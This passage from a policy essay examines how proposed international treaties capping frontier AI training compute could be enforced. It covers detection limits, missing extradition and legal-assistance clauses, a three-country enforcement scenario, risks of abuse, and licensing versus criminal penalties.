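Detection is weak because many experiments are small. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed around half of those methods with less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. A foreign government could also plausibly deny that it knew about the work, so other states would find it hard to justify a penalty. Enforcement is also too slow, because a published method can spread around the world in hours and nobody can take it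 back.

AI does slightly better on gatekeepers. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the frontier, and authorities could interview them, run sting operations or reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

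Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Most companies and investors would plausibly obey. A ban would work less well against AI systems that do research themselves, since people can copy them easily and smaller ones run on ordinary computers. But monitoring an AI system closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person.

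### How far the comparison can be trusted

Six features that a regime either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, and there are only a handful of comparable regimes in history. With so few cases, no statistical test could show which features matter. It is also easy to find features that fit the outcomes once you know them.

Applying one field's enforcement model to another has had disappointing results before. Cuéllar's *Past as Prologue* treated the aviation treaties as precedents for cooperation against cybercrime. The Budapest Convention includes a form of the duty to extradite or prosecute, yet prosecutions for cybercrime remain rare. Unlike a hijacker, who has to walk through an airport, a hacker can work from home.

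Governments also tend to create strong regimes where success is already likely. The American chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was developing substitutes and came to support international controls. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a poor guide to what a similar treaty would achieve against an industry determined to resist it.

The same selection could work in favour of an AI agreement, because the obstacles that now prevent one would be smaller in any world where states had reached one. Scher and colleagues expect states to adopt something like their draft treaty only if concern about AI is widespread. Whistleblowers would then be more common, and governments more willing to act, than they are today.

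The largest difference between AI and the older regimes is how much failure people can accept. Eleven hijackings in four years was an excellent result for American aviation, but eleven training runs that each produced an uncontrollable system would be a disaster. If each serious attempt has the same independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

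| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |

If attempts were independent, even a regime that stopped 95% of them would probably fail at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, because good enforcement would discourage people from trying and one success might encourage others. Dugan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts.

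The table also counts every violation as equally serious, but the first run above a low ceiling would probably do little harm, since people already use models that exceed the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A ceiling far below the dangerous level gives governments room for some failures, although better algorithms reduce that margin every year. But a low ceiling is also harder to enforce than a high one.

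### What a leaky limit could still achieve

Supporters of limits reply that imperfect enforcement can still be useful, because delay gives researchers more time to make AI systems safe and governments more time to prepare. If progress in algorithms were proportional to research effort, cutting that effort to 10% would make a year of progress take ten years. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could choose the most promising ideas and use AI to help them.

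Inspectors may not need to make cheating impossible. Ansari argues that hardware should meet a standard like that of international nuclear inspections, which aim to reveal tampering. Under that standard, a violation is tolerable if other states discover it early enough to shut it down, as they did with the illegal emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals.

Delay is less useful if it mainly restrains careful developers. The bribery research suggests that less scrupulous competitors may take their place, and a violator working in secret could catch up with laboratories that obeyed the law. The methamphetamine case also shows how quickly a market can recover when buyers find another supplier. AI chips are much harder to replace than the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, so a violator who needed thousands of chips would have to pay more and wait longer, but could use a banned algorithm for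 free if it had already been published.

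## What law enforcement clauses would an AI agreement need?

AI treaty drafters have written much more about inspecting chips than about arresting people. Three published drafts would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, and none has a clause on extradition, mutual legal assistance (MLA) or an offence that every member must punish.

### What the drafts contain

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves enforcement almost entirely to national governments. Member states would have to investigate credible threats and report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspected of building a highly dangerous system. The Council can impose sanctions, but it has no police or prosecutors, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The draft does not mention penalties for the people involved.

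Its most useful enforcement article would require each government to have an emergency plan for halting a training run around the time it crossed the limit, and to test that plan regularly. Testing would soon show whether any official had the power to switch off a data centre.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is more specific and would require each member to penalise restricted research heavily enough to deter it. It sets no such requirement for training runs above the limit. Members must ban these runs and halt any they discover, but they could comply while punishing them only with fines. An offence punishable only by a fine would not meet the one-year prison threshold in modern extradition treaties.

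*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has nearly the same enforcement articles. Its drafters admit in the introduction that they are "not well-versed in international law". In both versions, the drafters expect several treaties to share the work in practice, so the missing clauses could go in a separate one.

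| | Miotti's draft | MIRI draft | Book version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for people | Left to each state | Required for restricted research | Required for restricted research |
| Stopping a run | Tested emergency plans | The state that discovers it must halt it | The state that discovers it must halt it |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Left to later talks | Needs the consent of both the United States and China | Needs a majority of a 15-member council |
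| Whistleblowers | "Appropriate protections" | Asylum, safe travel and a ban on retaliation | Asylum, safe travel and a ban on retaliation |
| Extradition, MLA, common offence | None | None | None |

Whistleblowers get the most detailed protection. Both MIRI versions cover employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from speaking out. Some insiders would probably use these protections, since Cappelletti reports that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the American bill.

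Members of the MIRI agreement could respond to a state or company that persists with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and then with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. A member that used force would have to publish its target and its conditions for stopping, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The draft covers penalties at home and attacks on data centres abroad, but it gives one member's police no way to ask another's to hand over a suspect or evidence such as a hard drive.

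Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections in the MIRI draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also requires each member to criminalise the banned activities, apply that law to its citizens anywhere in the world, and give other members legal assistance. Copying those few sentences into the draft would be the quickest way to improve it.

### Eight clauses and their models

Governments could model each missing clause on an existing treaty or, for peer review, on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

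| Clause | Model | What it would add | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common offence | Chemical Weapons Convention | Dual criminality among all members | Members may update their laws at different times |
| Grounds of jurisdiction | Hague Convention on hijacking | At least one state able to try each suspect | Several states may claim a case, or none may want it |
| Extradite or prosecute | Hague Convention | No automatic refuge in a suspect's home country | Prosecutors can drop the case |
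| Urgent preservation | Budapest Convention | Logs and weights survive until a formal request arrives | The training run continues |
| Contact points | Budapest Convention | Somebody to call at any hour | Nobody publishes how fast they respond |
| Joint investigations | UN convention against organised crime | Shared evidence without a request for each item | A government can still hold evidence back |
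| Seizure of chips | 1988 UN drug convention | A freeze on hardware in another country | Copies of the model elsewhere |
| Peer review | FATF | A cost for states that neglect enforcement | Laws that nobody applies, and little pressure on great powers |

The common offence should be narrow. It could cover anyone who knowingly trains a model without the required permission, runs an undeclared cluster, supplies chips for either purpose or lies to inspectors. Its maximum sentence should be at least four years, so that investigators could use several existing routes to evidence. The CLOUD Act agreements and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation require a maximum of at least three years, and the UN treaties on organised crime and cybercrime require at least four.

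The offence should also refer to the latest limit the treaty's technical body had published when the run began, so that a foreign judge could look it up. Similarly, under the UN drug conventions, a UN commission votes to control a new substance and members must then follow. Each member still has to change its own list, however, and some are slow to do so.

In the MIRI draft, any unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption may be useful in a dispute between governments, but a criminal court should not adopt it, because prosecutors normally have to prove what a defendant intended. Prosecutors would not need the presumption if training without permission were itself a crime.

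The Hague Convention's rules on jurisdiction are a close precedent for rented chips. When a company rents an aircraft without a crew, the convention gives jurisdiction to the state where that company is based, as well as to the state where the aircraft is registered and the state where it lands with the hijacker on board. An AI treaty could give jurisdiction to the state where the chips are, the state where the customer is based and the state where the operators work. Britain would then have to drop the rule in its bill that work done wholly abroad is never an offence.

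A preservation clause would need a special rule for model weights, because a court may want them as evidence but keeping them preserves what the treaty is meant to prevent. The safest rule would be to copy the logs, disconnect the weights from every network and leave them where they are. This rule would also close a gap in the MIRI draft, which gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but someone inside could still send the weights out over the internet.

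Contact points would be more useful if the officer on duty could order a stop as well as pass on a message. Miotti proposes a hotline between national leaders, which might help in a confrontation between governments but seems too high-level for dealing with a suspicious account at a cloud company.

The 1988 drug convention obliges members to freeze traffickers' equipment at another member's request, so that a court can later confiscate it. Freezing AI chips would also stop the training run using them. Rented chips belong to the cloud company, which may be innocent, so an AI treaty should let a state freeze one customer's use of them without cutting off the company's other customers.

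Peer reviewers could measure results more easily than FATF's evaluators can. They could call a contact point without warning, report a fictitious training run on a test cluster and time how long the authorities took to shut it down. The MIRI draft provides for reviews of AI models and of the agreement itself, but not of how well members' police and courts enforce it.

### A firm in one state, chips in another, engineers in a third

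In a note on restricted research, Scher and colleagues consider a company that hires somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their proposed ban on assisting such research would make each state responsible for prohibiting its own part, but it doesn't specify how the three countries' police should work together.

Suppose a company registered in state A rents a thousand H100s from a cloud provider in state B, and its engineers operate them from state C. All three states have joined the MIRI agreement. The company has told the provider that it is only running an existing model for customers. On day 8 of a planned 29-day run, inspectors in B notice that the chips are exchanging far more data than that work requires.

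The draft obliges State B to halt the training run, which it can do within hours because the provider can cut off the customer. State A could order the directors to stop and State C could arrest the engineers, but the run might continue unattended until somebody in State B switched off the chips.

By then the run has used about 28% of the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, and the company's lawyers will say that it never meant to go over. Prosecutors who could charge only a completed violation would have no case, and those who charged an attempt would have to prove that the company planned to exceed the ceiling. The sooner inspectors acted, the weaker the criminal case would be. An offence of training without permission avoids this problem, because the run passed 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft begins to require approval, in its first seven hours.

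The engineers may also have saved a copy of the unfinished model in C, and could use it to resume training on other chips. B needs C to isolate that copy the same day. Under the MIRI draft's dispute procedure, B could raise its concern with C, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. With a preservation clause and contact points, an officer in B could call an officer in C directly.

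| State | What is there | Could it prosecute? | Where the case could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company, its directors and its accounts | Only if its law covers what its companies do abroad | The government may want to protect the company |
| B | The chips, logs and billing records | Yes, because the computing happened there | The suspects are elsewhere |
| C | The engineers and their laptops | Yes, if operating chips remotely counts as training | Most of the evidence is in A and B |

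B has the best evidence, but the engineers are in C. Under the draft as written, B could obtain them only through whatever extradition treaty it already had with C. The added clauses would require C to surrender the engineers or give the case to its own prosecutors. Those prosecutors would need B's logs to prove what happened and A's board papers to prove who ordered it. Getting both could take months, but at that stage the delay would affect only the trial.

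A weak prosecution could also protect the engineers from a serious one. Many states refuse to extradite someone who has already been tried for the same conduct, so if C held a quick trial and imposed a small fine, B might never be able to prosecute them. The Budapest Convention encourages states with competing claims to consult about who should prosecute, but it does not settle whose claim takes priority.

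If C stayed outside the agreement, the engineers would probably escape trial, but B could still stop the run. If A stayed outside, the company would keep its money and could try again elsewhere. B's absence would be the worst case, because A and C could not lawfully switch off the chips. Their best hope would be for police in C to make the engineers shut the run down. An agreement should therefore prioritise recruiting states with large data centres. The MIRI draft gives such states a reason to join, because members would generally refuse to sell chips to outsiders.

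### Would vague offences punish ordinary research?

Researchers have good reason to worry about how broad the existing texts are. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance, so a developer might be liable for what someone else could do to a model. The book version of the MIRI treaty restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more efficient to develop or use, and all research into AI beyond machine learning.

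Scher and colleagues use a narrower test. They restrict advances in general-purpose training that would bring models significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed to reach it, and they exempt specialised work such as drug discovery. But researchers often cannot know before an experiment whether the improvement will be that large.

They also cite American controls on cryptography as a precedent, but for researchers that history is closer to a warning. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution.

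Supporters of a ban can answer much of this by punishing only what people can measure in advance. A developer can calculate how many FLOP a training run will use, and a data centre's owner can count its chips. Such a narrow offence would also answer Reason's objection to the American bill's list of banned traits.

Licensing could handle the less certain cases. Under both MIRI versions, researchers could ask an international research division whether the rules allowed a project. Neither version makes the answer binding, but both should, so that nobody could go to prison for relying on it. The British bill would also give a defence to someone who did not intend to break the law, could not reasonably have known they were breaking it and took all reasonable precautions, and it would create a self-reporting scheme for accidental discoveries.

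These answers seem strong for training runs but weak for research bans. Punishing small experiments of uncertain importance would require a vague law. A government could instead leave them to licensing and accept that some people would ignore the rules.

### Could governments misuse the requests?

An authoritarian government could accuse a critic of secret AI research, and the charge would be plausible against almost anyone with a computer science degree. Monitoring could also make critics easier to find. The book version would let inspectors track the location of people who had worked in restricted fields, whereas Scher and colleagues mention tracking only their employment.

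Under the MIRI draft, a developer that wants approval for a medium-sized run must disclose its training code and data, and the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. A French company might reasonably fear that its methods would reach American and Chinese competitors. The book version protects trade secrets better, because the agency would keep the information to itself unless it found a violation.

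Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That may be a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't address the risk that police will arrest a researcher on a false charge.

A refusal clause would help more. The 1997 UN convention on terrorist bombings abolishes the political offence exception for the crimes it covers, but it lets a state refuse extradition or legal assistance if the state has substantial grounds to believe that the real aim is to punish somebody for their politics, religion or nationality. If an AI treaty had the same clause and a duty to extradite or prosecute, the country of refuge could try a suspect who had a well-founded fear of persecution elsewhere. Members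 could also agree to use shared evidence only for AI offences. These safeguards would not protect a dissident if both governments were willing to abuse the process.

An AI agreement would need a clause protecting whistleblowers from extradition. A researcher who exposed a secret state project would probably have broken a secrecy law, and the home government could request extradition for that offense without mentioning AI. The MIRI draft forbids criminal action against people who report violations in good faith, but a judge might not be able to rely on that protection unless the treaty expressly made it a ground for refusing extradition.

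### Is criminal law too slow?

Scher and colleagues calculate that a thousand H100s could reach the ceiling in about 12 days. Neither 12 days nor 29 days is long enough for a court to try anyone. The 29-day figure is longer because it assumes slightly lower utilisation and a more precise number format, which halves the chips' speed.

Governments could stop AI work by administrative order instead of through criminal law. Under ControlAI's bill, the Home Secretary could suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that somebody was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction, even when nobody had broken the law, if an AI system's dangerous skills were approaching a level that threatened national security. The direction could last six months and be renewed, and anyone who ignored it could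 face up to two years in prison. Neither measure would require a court order. Powers this broad need a quick appeal process after they are used, and the bill does not provide one, though a company could still ask the ordinary courts to review the decision.

Licensing is faster still, because a run cannot lawfully begin without approval. The two MIRI versions differ on what happens when officials don't respond. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored run in writing, so either government could block a competitor by not answering. *If Anyone Builds It* treats 30 days of silence as approval, although the agency can extend the deadline. Automatic approval is fairer to developers, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous run through.

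Civil penalties suit careless companies better than prison does. The British bill would use them against cloud providers that failed to keep a register of their customers. Regulators can usually impose such penalties with less proof than a criminal conviction requires. They can also collect them from a company whose directors are abroad, if it has assets in the country.

Civil penalties are hard to enforce abroad, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines and states do not extradite people for regulatory breaches. MLA treaties and CLOUD Act agreements mainly cover criminal cases. A country that relied entirely on licences and civil penalties would therefore lose most of the help that foreign police could give. To keep that help, it would need a narrow criminal offence of deliberately evading the licensing system.

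Regulators could, however, start helping each other before any treaty existed. More than 120 securities regulators have signed a 2002 memorandum under which they obtain bank and trading records for each other without a criminal case. AI regulators could agree to do the same with billing records and training logs. In the three-state example, B's regulator could then send the records to A and C without waiting for an MLA request, but C would still need a criminal law to arrest the engineers.
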